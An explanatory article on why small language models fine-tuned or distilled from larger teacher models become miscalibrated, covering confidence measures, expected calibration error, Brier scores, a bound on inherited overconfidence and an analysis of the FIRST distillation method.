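# Miscalibration in small language models fine-tuned on a larger model's outputs

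## Calibration, and how a small model is trained on a larger one's answers

Many small language models, those with a few billion parameters, get much of their skill at answering questions from a larger model. Developers collect answers from the larger model, called the teacher, and train the small one, called the student, to reproduce them. A long-standing worry is that the student learns the teacher's confident tone without the knowledge that justifies it.

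*FIRST* (Shum, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of a confident error. Asked whether Oslo or Helsinki is farther north, a fine-tuned model answered Oslo with a confidence of 0.92. Helsinki is farther north, by about a quarter of a degree. A second small model, trained on a teacher's probabilities instead of fixed text, gave the same wrong answer with a confidence of 0.83. Plenty of people would make this mistake too. The 0.92 confidence is the more serious problem, because anyone who double-checks only the low-confidence answers will miss the error.

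One wrong answer about Oslo is not enough evidence that students are overconfident in general. Even if they are, the teacher's answers may not be the cause, because small models that never had a teacher might be just as overconfident. A student may also do well on the kind of task it was trained for but badly on others. This matters to organisations that run small models on their own hardware, where the developer does not monitor them.

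### Confidence and three ways to read it

Confidence is the probability a model gives its own answer. A model is calibrated when that probability agrees with how often it is right: of 100 answers at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

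A model whose mean confidence exceeds its accuracy is overconfident, and the difference between the two is its overconfidence gap.

At least three numbers could count as a language model's confidence, whereas an image classifier usually has one obvious choice. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts earlier research by the same three candidates.

The first is token probability. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. For multiple-choice questions, Shum and colleagues restrict the model to the option letters and use the probability of the letter it picks as its confidence. A longer answer needs a rule for combining the probabilities of its tokens. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, so that long answers do not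 score lower just because they are long.

Kim and Kang also showed that this reading depends heavily on the text before the answer. They held each answer fixed and changed only that text, for five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. The mean token probability of the answer was 0.149 when it followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. The models appear underconfident in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set under the first measurement, and overconfident in all 20 under the second. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete without the method used to measure its confidence.

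Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. This works with any model that produces text, but the percentages may not behave like probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave confidences for four mutually exclusive options, which should have summed to 100%. The average sums ran from roughly 198% to 315% when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when it presented the answer as the user's. Small models also tend to give the same figure whatever the question. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 trivia questions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more on 91.7% of trials, although most of them were right only 59% to 76% of the time. This is a single-author preprint that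 used one terse prompt, and Cacioli limits the finding to that set-up. A richer prompt might produce a more useful figure.

Finally, one can ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most common answer turns up in 6 of 10 samples, so the confidence is 0.6. The method requires several generations per question and measures how stable the answers are. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters roughly 6,100 questions about company filings. For every question a model got wrong, and for a random 1,500 of those it got right, Wang drew eight extra answers, then weighted the results to represent the full set. Even when all eight matched the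 original answer, 15% to 23% of the answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B's answers were unanimous on 82% of questions, compared with 36% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Measuring the error

No finite test can check the calibration condition at every value of *p*. The usual way round this is to sort answers into bins of similar confidence, compare mean confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, giving larger bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

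$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* the number of bins and |*B*ₘ| the number of answers in bin *m*. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at confidence 0.6, of which 20 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 0.7, so the difference between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. Accuracy in the second bin is 0.5, so the difference is 0.1. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

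In this example the overconfidence gap is also 0.16 (mean confidence 0.78, accuracy 0.62), because the model is overconfident in both bins. If 28 of the 40 answers at 0.6 had been right, the model would be underconfident by 0.1 in that bin. The ECE would still be 0.16, but the overconfidence gap would shrink to 0.08. A high ECE on its own therefore does not prove overconfidence.

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, warn that the number of bins, and the choice between equal widths and equal counts, can hide miscalibration. Kim and Kang's results suggest that the choice of prompt matters more for language models. They compared the ECE of stated confidence with that of token probability, and found that the difference between the two shifted by 0.005 to 0.027 when they changed the method of estimating ECE, and by 0.287 on average when they changed the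 prompt before the answer.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it, as both bins in the worked example do. The diagram doesn't show how many answers are in each bin, so a large dip may come from a handful of questions.

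Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence is useless, but its ECE is zero because it is right a quarter of the time. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image classifier from the 1990s with a 110-layer one from 2016 on the same 100-class data set. The newer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the older one.

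The guessing model's confidence is also no help in telling right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for both. The standard measure of this ability is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The guessing model's AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Google's small model Gemma 3 4B came close to this. It answered 57.2% of trivia questions correctly, stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them, and had an AUROC of 0.554. The same preprint reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples. Cacioli computes this by counting the samples that match the reference answer, which requires the answer key, so the figure doesn't show that agreement alone is almost infallible. Wang's unanimous errors are a better guide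 to how well agreement works without a key.

The Brier score, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses as a check on ECE, takes both properties into account. For each answer, subtract the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the confidence and square the result; the score is the mean of these squares, and lower is better. When all answers in a bin have the same confidence, it splits into two parts:

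$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2 + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

The first part of the Brier score is miscalibration, and the second is large when bins mix right and wrong answers. In the worked example they are 0.028 and 0.226, for a total of 0.254. The random guesser gets a better score, 0 + 0.1875, although it is right 25 times in 100 and the other model is right 62 times. This happens because the score evaluates only the confidence, so neither ECE nor the Brier score means much without the accuracy.

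### Three ways to train the student

In hard-label fine-tuning, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on the text. At each position, the target probability is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token. If *c* is the text so far and *y* is the next token in the teacher's answer, the student's loss is −log π(*y* | *c*), where π is the student's probability. The same formula applies whether the text came from a teacher, a person or a benchmark's answer key. An overconfident student is therefore only weak evidence that the teacher caused the overconfidence, until someone has trained a comparable model on other text.

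The well-known early case is *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). Taori and colleagues started with 175 human-written examples and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these in three hours. In blind comparisons judged by five of them, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Yet they found that Alpaca invented facts more often than text-davinci-003 did. In one example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, though the capital has been Dodoma since 1974. The answer is fluent but wrong, and because they report no probability for it, it can't be used to judge Alpaca's calibration.

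Soft-label distillation replaces the single right token with the teacher's whole distribution. Suppose that after "The capital of Tanzania is" the teacher gives Dodoma 0.7 and Dar es Salaam 0.3 (invented figures). One written answer contains one of the two names and no trace of the other. The soft label passes on both numbers, and the student's loss becomes

$$-\sum_a q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi(a \mid c),$$

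where *q* is the teacher's probability for each possible next token *a*. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and if *q* puts everything on one token it turns back into the hard-label loss.

This route requires the teacher's probabilities and normally a vocabulary that teacher and student share. Storage is also a practical obstacle. Shum and colleagues estimate that full distributions for 100,000 texts of 2,048 tokens would fill about 120 terabytes. They kept only the five most likely tokens at each position, which together accounted for over 95% of the probability.

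Both routes usually train the student on text it did not write, but in use the student continues from its own text, including its mistakes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a student that makes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. The teacher's solution does not contain that step, so it does not show how to continue from it. Such errors can compound. In the classical analysis of imitation learning, which Song and Zheng cite, a small error rate ε at each step can lead to a total error on the order of ε*T*² over *T* steps in the worst case.

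On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student generate text and the teacher score it token by token. A common score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the token to the student's. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The simplest version needs only the teacher's probability for each token the student generated, while fuller versions compare the two models' whole distributions at each position. Either way, the teacher has to run on new text from the student, so stored answers are not enough.

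The choice of training method often depends on access to the teacher. A closed model accessed through an interface often returns only text, which leaves hard-label fine-tuning. Shum and colleagues point out, however, that text-davinci-003 could return the probabilities of its five most likely tokens, enough for a truncated soft label. Song and Zheng also describe methods that train the student on text it writes itself, even when the teacher returns only text. These methods either train a separate judge on the teacher's answers or derive a marking scheme from them. They reward whole responses and do not recover the teacher's token probabilities, which strict on-policy distillation relies on.

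Authors use the word "distillation" for all of these methods. Shum and colleagues call training on a closed model's text "black-box distillation", though they concede that it could equally count as generating extra data and fine-tuning on it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the seven models in Cacioli's trivia test, has the word in its name and was trained by its developer on text written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. Cacioli's other preprint describes "distilling" a model's own repeated answers into a stated percentage, with no larger teacher. Below, "hard-label fine-tuning" means training on a teacher's text, whatever its authors call it, while "soft-label distillation" and "on-policy distillation" always involve the teacher's token probabilities.

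### Unseen questions and unseen tasks

A student model can be tested on new questions of a familiar kind or on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Shum and colleagues trained some models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and tested them on other questions from the same set. They trained other models on the Alpaca data, a broad mix of instructions, and tested them on CommonsenseQA and on the elementary science questions of OpenBookQA. Only the second setup is out of domain, meaning that the test covers tasks or subjects unlike those in the fine-tuning data. In that setup, one of their fine-tuned students had an ECE of 21.6% and an accuracy of 28.3%. Out of domain refers only to the fine-tuning data, and the underlying model may well have been trained on text about the subject in its earlier, much larger training.

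Averages over many subjects can hide miscalibration within each one. Li and colleagues show a language model with an ECE of 0.02 over five exam subjects combined but a higher ECE on each subject alone, because overconfidence in one subject cancelled underconfidence in another within the same bins. For someone asking only virology questions, the relevant figure is the virology ECE, which was the highest of the five.

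The same difficulty limits the most common repair, temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number *T* before they become probabilities. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a *T* below 1 makes them more extreme. Practitioners fit *T* on held-out questions with known answers. The division preserves the order of the scores, so the model's top choice and accuracy don't change. In Guo and colleagues' 110-layer classifier, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method assumes that the held-out questions come from the same distribution as the questions the model will face in use, which may not hold when a student model is given an unfamiliar task.

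## Theory: what copying a teacher's answers should do to a student's confidence

Hard-label fine-tuning lowers the average of −log π over the tokens the teacher wrote, a quantity called cross-entropy. The point where this average is lowest shows how confident a fully trained student should be. Take a group of questions that the student cannot tell apart, and suppose the teacher's recorded answer is A for a share *a* of them and B for the rest. A student that gives A the probability *c* has an average loss of

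$$-a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c),$$

which is lowest at *c* = *a*. With *a* = 0.7, the loss is 0.61 at *c* = 0.7 and 0.76 at *c* = 0.9. Statisticians call a loss "proper" if predicting the true frequency minimises it. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give squared error, the basis of the Brier score, as another example.

This formula doesn't include the correct answer. The student's best probabilities are the frequencies of the recorded answers, so a student perfectly fitted to a teacher's answers is calibrated to what the teacher would say. It would also be calibrated to the truth if the recorded answers came from a reliable answer key, but it may not be where the teacher is wrong.

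Shum and colleagues attribute overconfidence in fine-tuned models to the loss, because its target for the recorded token is always 1. This explanation holds for a single example, but over many similar examples with different answers, the loss is lowest when the student gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in those examples. Hard labels alone therefore need not make a student overconfident. The student's confidence also depends on which answers the developer records and how many times the student trains on them.

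### Top answers and sampled answers

Suppose a calibrated teacher gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, so the first is right for 70% of such questions. If a developer always records the teacher's most likely answer, the training data contains only the first answer, and the student fits that data best with a confidence of 1.0. Its accuracy is 0.7, so it is overconfident by 0.3 even though its teacher was calibrated.

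The developer could instead sample answers at temperature 1, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. The first answer then makes up 70% of the records, and the student's best confidence is 0.7, the same as its accuracy. Sampling at an intermediate temperature, such as 0.5, turns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.84 and 0.16.

| Teacher's probability for its top answer | Recorded answers | Student's best confidence | Student's accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Share of recorded answers that are wrong |
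|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | top answer only | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% |
| 0.70 | sampled at temperature 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 36% |
| 0.70 | sampled at temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 42% |
| 0.95 | sampled at temperature 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 32% |

(The last column assumes that, within the group, the teacher's random draw has no bearing on which answer is right.)

Sampling the teacher's answers at temperature 1 produces the best-calibrated student, even though it gives the least accurate training data. A developer who looks only at the quality of the data would prefer the teacher's top answers. Drawing many samples and keeping the most common one has the same effect as recording the top answer.

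*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a matching pattern in trained students. Students trained only on the teacher's top choice were calibrated against that choice, so their confidence matched how often they agreed with it. Students trained on the teacher's full distribution were underconfident by the same measure because, as in the example above, a student that copies the 0.7 exactly will agree with the teacher's top answer every time but with a confidence of only 0.7.

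Soft-label distillation and training on answers sampled at temperature 1 have the same ideal result, a student that matches the teacher's probabilities. Soft labels are less noisy because each sampled answer is a single draw from those probabilities. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes this lower variance as a reason to use soft labels, especially when there are few examples.

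In the last row of the table, the teacher is miscalibrated. It gives 0.95 to answers that are right 70% of the time, and its student ends up almost as overconfident as one trained on top answers alone. This case is realistic because teachers are usually instruction-tuned models, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that instruction tuning harms calibration. Text classifiers can have a similar problem. According to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, ordinary cross-entropy training often leaves a teacher with nearly all its probability on one class, so its soft labels add little to the hard label.

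### A limit on inherited overconfidence

No real student reaches the lowest possible loss, and a small one may stay far from it, but calibration doesn't require a perfect fit. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its confidence values would lower its expected loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove a similar equivalence for whole answers from language models, where confidence is the share of samples that agree in meaning. In their example, a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Making its most likely answer less likely on those questions would lower the loss, and they conjecture that training makes such easy improvements.

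This conjecture does not hold for every kind of model. Błasiok and colleagues describe a case with two overlapping classes, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. Logistic regression, which can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, is badly miscalibrated in this case even at its lowest possible loss. The conjecture has better support for large neural networks, which are more flexible. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. The theory also covers supervised fine-tuning, but only on questions like those in the training data, and only if the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing.

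Call a student well fitted if, on new questions from the training domain, its confidence matches how often it gives the teacher's answer. Let *S* be the student's answer, *T* the teacher's recorded answer and *Y* the truth. The student's mean confidence is then P(*S* = *T*), and its accuracy is P(*S* = *Y*). Whenever the student agrees with the teacher, either the teacher is right, in which case the student is right too, or the teacher is wrong. Therefore

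$$P(S=T)\;\le\;P(S=Y)+P(T\neq Y),$$

and moving one term to the left gives

$$P(S=T)-P(S=Y)\;\le\;P(T\neq Y).$$

In domain, a well-fitted student's overconfidence gap is at most the teacher's error rate, measured on the teacher's recorded answers. If 10% of those answers are wrong, the student can be overconfident by at most 10 percentage points. The same reasoning applies within each confidence bin and also limits underconfidence, so if the student's confidence matches its agreement with the teacher in every bin, its expected calibration error (ECE) cannot exceed 10%.

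The inherited gap will often be smaller than this limit. Its exact size is

$$P(S=T\neq Y)-P(S=Y\neq T),$$

the share of questions on which the student repeats a teacher's error, minus the share on which the student is right and the teacher wrong. Suppose the teacher gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and the student repeats 6 of those errors and answers 1 of the 10 correctly. The gap is 0.05. It reaches the limit only when the student repeats every error, as in the first row of the table.

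Real students may not be well fitted, so it helps to split the whole gap into two parts:

$$\text{gap}=\bigl[\text{mean confidence}-P(S=T)\bigr]+\bigl[P(S=T)-P(S=Y)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the student's overconfidence about what the teacher would answer, and the second is the overconfidence it inherits from the teacher's errors. Researchers can measure both by giving the teacher the same test questions. Suppose a student has a mean confidence of 0.90, agrees with its teacher on 80% of questions and is right on 72%, while the teacher is wrong on 12%. The gap between the student's confidence and accuracy is 0.18, which is above the limit of 0.12. Of that gap, 0.10 comes from overconfidence about the teacher's answers and 0.08 from inherited errors, so the teacher's mistakes explain less than half of it.

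### Causes of a larger gap

If a reliable answer key replaces the teacher, *T* always equals *Y* and the limit is zero, but fine-tuned models can still be overconfident. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to sort newsgroup articles into 15 categories. On new articles from the same categories, BERT was overconfident, with an ECE of 9.5% compared with 4.0% for a simpler convolutional network. BERT was also more accurate, at 87.4% against 83.9%. No teacher was involved, so something else must have caused the overconfidence.

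Kong and colleagues' explanation is that a very large model can fit a small set of labels too closely. Repeated training makes this easier. The earlier result, that the best confidence is 0.7, assumed that the student could not tell the questions apart. By a second or third pass, it may recognise individual questions, each of which typically has one recorded answer. The training loss is then lowest when the student gives every recorded answer a probability of 1, whether or not the answer is correct, and even if the developer sampled it at temperature 1. If these extreme probabilities carry over to new questions, the student becomes overconfident about them too.

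Błasiok and colleagues use the same distinction between training loss and loss on new data to explain why older image classifiers, such as the 110-layer network of Guo and colleagues, were poorly calibrated. Those networks fitted small data sets exactly. Large language models often see their pretraining text only once, so their training loss stays close to their loss on new text. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is often closer to how the older classifiers were trained. Shum and colleagues, for instance, trained their students for three passes over the data.

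However, supervised fine-tuning can leave calibration largely intact. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral: the pretrained model, one fine-tuned on instructions with cross-entropy, and one further trained on preferences between answers with a different loss. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This comparison within one model family doesn't establish how many training passes are safe.

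A student may be too small to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. This should make it less accurate, but it is less clear why it should make it overconfident. Cross-entropy becomes very large when a student gives almost no probability to the recorded answer, so a student that cannot predict the teacher well does best by spreading its probability. The small pretrained models tested by Nakkiran and colleagues fit this expectation. As counterevidence, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) compares the reliability diagrams of a large teacher and its small student to illustrate that distillation does not necessarily transfer calibration.

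Size cannot be the whole explanation for such failures. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) trained image and text classifiers on a teacher's probabilities in more than 20 settings. Some students had the same architecture as their teacher, so they could in principle have matched it exactly. Most of the students still exaggerated the teacher's confidence. In the image tasks, they were even less confident than the teacher on examples where its confidence was low, and in most of the language tasks, they were even more confident on examples where its confidence was high.

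Nagarajan and colleagues trace this exaggeration to gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which learns the strongest patterns in the data first. They prove for linear regression that distillation strengthens this tendency, and they argue that it can explain why some students become more accurate than their teachers. Their measurements compare the student's confidence with the teacher's, not with accuracy. If the teacher is underconfident, a student that exaggerates the teacher's confidence could be better calibrated than the teacher.

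Fine-tuning on thousands of answers that contain facts the student lacks may also teach it to answer whether or not it has the fact. Suppose the teacher is asked where a little-known chemist was born and correctly writes "She was born in Graz", but the student's pretraining data never mentioned her. Fine-tuning on that answer makes the student more likely to answer "Graz" to that question, and also more likely to answer any question about a birthplace with a city, stated as a fact. The teacher seldom writes "I don't know" in such cases, because it has the fact.

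If the student cannot tell one unknown chemist from another, its cross-entropy loss is lowest when it gives each city a probability equal to that city's share of the teacher's answers. It might name Vienna with a probability of 0.05. The sentence would sound certain, but the token probability would correctly show that the student is guessing. So within the training domain, missing facts should produce overconfident wording and too few abstentions, without necessarily distorting token probabilities.

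Stated confidence is more vulnerable to miscalibration because the student learns to reproduce the teacher's percentages like any other text. Suppose the teacher writes "95% sure" and is right 95% of the time. A student that copies the phrase but gets only 40% of the answers right is overconfident by 55 points, even though the teacher's error rate is only 5%. The limit derived above does not apply because the student is using a statement about the teacher's knowledge to describe its own answers.

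Token probabilities may also be less well calibrated than the argument suggests. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on invented biographies with six facts per person, such as birthplace and employer. For a person absent from the training data, the best prediction gives each birthplace or employer a probability equal to its overall frequency. Instead, the models began making confident wrong predictions about such people as soon as they started learning facts about the people in the training data. They were still less confident about the unseen people than about those they had learned.

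Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on new people. Within the first few hundred steps, performance on the original people collapsed, while the models learned very little about the new ones. Training on unfamiliar facts could therefore widen the overconfidence gap by lowering accuracy, even if confidence did not rise. These experiments had no teacher, so they make the missing-facts argument plausible but do not test it. Experiments that vary what the teacher knows test it more directly. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mismatch in on-policy distillation, where the teacher has information during training that the student will lack when deployed.

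The inequality between *S*, *T* and *Y* is a matter of logic, so it holds for any set of questions, with the teacher's error rate on that set. But the link between the student's confidence and P(*S* = *T*) no longer holds outside the training domain. The loss averages over the training questions only, so two students with the same loss can behave very differently on other questions. One might be certain and wrong every time, which would be a gap of 1, and the other might be underconfident.

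Kong and colleagues also tested BERT on articles from five newsgroup categories that they had left out of its training. None of the 15 labels it could choose was right for these articles, so its confidence should have been as low as possible, but it often chose one with high confidence. A broadly pretrained student may do better on subjects that its pretraining covered, though the theory does not predict whether fine-tuning will preserve its calibration on them.

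### Telling the causes apart

If recording only top answers causes the gap, soft labels from a calibrated teacher should remove it in domain, and so should answers sampled at temperature 1 if the student sees them only once. Soft labels should also help if repeated passes cause the gap, because a student that memorises a soft label of 0.7 gives that answer a probability of 0.7. An improvement from soft labels therefore does not show which was the cause, but training for a single pass would help to separate them. After one pass, a student trained on top answers should still be overconfident if it has learned to predict them well, while overconfidence from memorised examples should largely disappear.

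Training a second student on an answer key, using the same questions and the same number of passes through the data, would show how much overconfidence arises without teacher errors. If soft labels don't improve the student's calibration at all, the teacher's own calibration is the first thing to check.

A more accurate teacher could make the student either less or more overconfident. A teacher with a lower error rate has less overconfidence for the student to inherit, so the gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy should shrink. Under the missing-facts argument, the gap could grow, because a teacher with more knowledge will answer more questions on which the student can only guess. This growth should appear mainly in the student's wording, its stated percentages and how rarely it abstains.

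A better teacher can also do harm for a reason unrelated to missing facts. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* notes that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, and that is not always the most accurate teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) uses this to explain why distillation sometimes works less well with a more accurate teacher. A fair test of whether missing facts cause harm would therefore vary the teacher's knowledge and keep its calibration the same.

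Researchers can test the effect of student size by training students of several sizes on the same answers and comparing how far each one's confidence exceeds its agreement with the teacher. If small size causes the excess, it should shrink as the student approaches the teacher's size. Nagarajan and colleagues' results suggest that some distortion would remain.

Testing a student on tasks unlike its training data can also help separate the causes. Inherited errors and memorised examples should both make a student overconfident on new questions of the kind it was trained on. If it is well calibrated on those but overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, the change of domain is the more likely cause, and the overconfidence may grow as the tasks become less familiar. But unfamiliar tasks may also be harder, and any model whose confidence does not fall with its accuracy will look worse on hard questions.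 Testing the model on the same tasks before fine-tuning would show how much of the overconfidence was already there.

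## The 2024 comparison of fine-tuned and distilled students on unseen tasks

Shum and colleagues trained some small student models on written answers and others on a larger teacher model's probabilities, then tested both kinds on unfamiliar tasks. They presented the results in November 2024 at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, but the models date from 2023. The students had 7 billion parameters and came from Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 and from OpenLlama, an independent reproduction of Llama 1. The largest teacher was a Llama with 33 billion parameters. They expected a 70-billion-parameter teacher to work better but lacked the resources to try one.

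### Hard-label students on familiar and unfamiliar questions

For the out-of-domain test, the hard-label students trained on the Alpaca data, which text-davinci-003 had written, and then answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. CommonsenseQA has five options per question and OpenBookQA has four, so guessing gets 20% and 25% right, respectively. Confidence is always the probability of the option letter the student picks.

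OpenLlama did worst on CommonsenseQA, with an accuracy of 28.3% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 21.6%. A model would get about the same accuracy if it answered 10% of the questions correctly without guessing and guessed the rest at random, with a 20% chance of being right on each (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28).

Mean confidence never differs from accuracy by more than the ECE, so OpenLlama's mean confidence was at most 28.3 + 21.6 = 49.9%. It was exactly 49.9% if the student was overconfident in every bin, which is plausible for such a weak model but can't be confirmed from the ECE alone. Even a mean confidence of 49.9% with 28.3% accuracy is a milder fault than the confidence of 0.92 in the Oslo example.

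Shum and colleagues also fine-tuned the same three models on CommonsenseQA's own training questions and evaluated them on the same test. The table compares the ECE of the two versions of each model.

| 7B model, hard labels | ECE after training on CommonsenseQA (%) | ECE after training on Alpaca (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 11.8 | 12.5 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 | 14.0 | 21.2 | 7.2 |
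| OpenLlama | 10.5 | 21.6 | 11.1 |

The increase in calibration error outside the training domain ranges from almost nothing to a doubling. Llama 1's increase of 0.7 points could easily be chance. CommonsenseQA's development set, which researchers often use because the official test answers are not public, has 1,221 questions. With that many questions, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the difference between mean confidence and accuracy is uncertain by a similar amount. The larger increases for Llama 2 and OpenLlama are harder to attribute to chance, but three models are too few to establish a typical size.

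The models in the middle column had no teacher, because people wrote the answers to CommonsenseQA's training questions. If those answers are mostly right, the models had few errors to learn, yet their ECE was still between 10.5% and 14.0%. Fine-tuning on fewer than 10,000 questions can therefore leave a model substantially miscalibrated even without a teacher, as Kong and colleagues had found with BERT. Llama 1 was about as miscalibrated after fine-tuning on human answers to familiar questions as it was after fine-tuning on model-written answers to unrelated instructions.

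### How the repair works

Shum and colleagues' remedy is FIRST, a form of soft-label distillation. It changes the teacher's probabilities before the student is trained on them, whereas ordinary temperature scaling adjusts a model that has already been trained. The student needs no further correction after training.

The first step is to run the teacher over the training text and store its five most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. Shum and colleagues used five tokens throughout and acknowledge that they did not rigorously study how many would be best.

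Next comes what they call "trustworthy maximization", which is meant to remove the teacher's own overconfidence. If *q*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for the *i*-th of the five tokens and *c* is the temperature, the printed formula gives the new target as

$$\tilde q_i=\frac{\exp(q_i/c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}\exp(q_j/c)}.$$

They tried temperatures between 0 and 1 and chose one using validation data, meaning examples held back from training.

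Finally, the student trains to match these targets. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(\tilde q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\tilde q_i\log\frac{\tilde q_i}{\pi_i},$$

where π*ᵢ* is the student's probability for the same token. This differs from the soft-label loss given earlier only by a term that doesn't depend on the student, so the student again does best by copying its targets exactly.

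The temperature formula divides a model's probabilities by *c* and then converts the results into probabilities again, whereas standard temperature scaling divides the raw scores by *T*. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical teacher that assigns 90% probability to one next token.

| Token | Teacher's probability | Printed formula, *c* = 1 | Printed formula, *c* = 0.3 | Standard scaling, *T* = 1.28 |
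|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.900 | 0.375 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Next | 0.050 | 0.160 | 0.048 | 0.086 |
| Next | 0.020 | 0.156 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Next | 0.010 | 0.154 | 0.042 | 0.024 |
| Next | 0.010 | 0.154 | 0.042 | 0.024 |

In standard scaling, a temperature of 1 changes nothing and anything lower makes the model more confident. At *T* = 0.5, the example's top probability of 0.90 would rise above 0.99, so searching between 0 and 1 would not correct an overconfident teacher. The range makes sense under the printed formula, because it includes temperatures that lower the top probability. In this example, the top probability stays roughly the same at a *c* of about 0.24, falls at higher temperatures and rises at lower ones. At *c* = 1, no token can receive more than 0.405. The search range therefore suggests that the formula is not just a misprint.

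However, the formula removes much of the difference in probability between the teacher's unlikely alternatives. In the example, the teacher gives the second token five times the probability of the fifth. After adjustment at *c* = 0.3 the ratio is about 1.1, while standard scaling with the same top probability keeps it at 3.5. The resulting target is close to that of label smoothing, an older technique that moves a fixed share of the probability from the recorded answer to the others. The formula better preserves a close second choice. If the teacher gives its two leading tokens 0.5 and 0.4, with little left for the rest, the adjusted probabilities are about 0.43 and 0.31.

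The student's ordinary writing may also suffer. When the teacher gives the next token a probability of 1, as it might for the second half of a split word, the target for that token at *c* = 0.3 is only 0.875. A student that learned this target exactly and sampled tokens according to its probabilities would choose a different token about one time in eight. This would not happen if the student always chose its most likely token, and a lower *c* would make it less frequent. A multiple-choice test can't detect the problem because the student only picks a letter.

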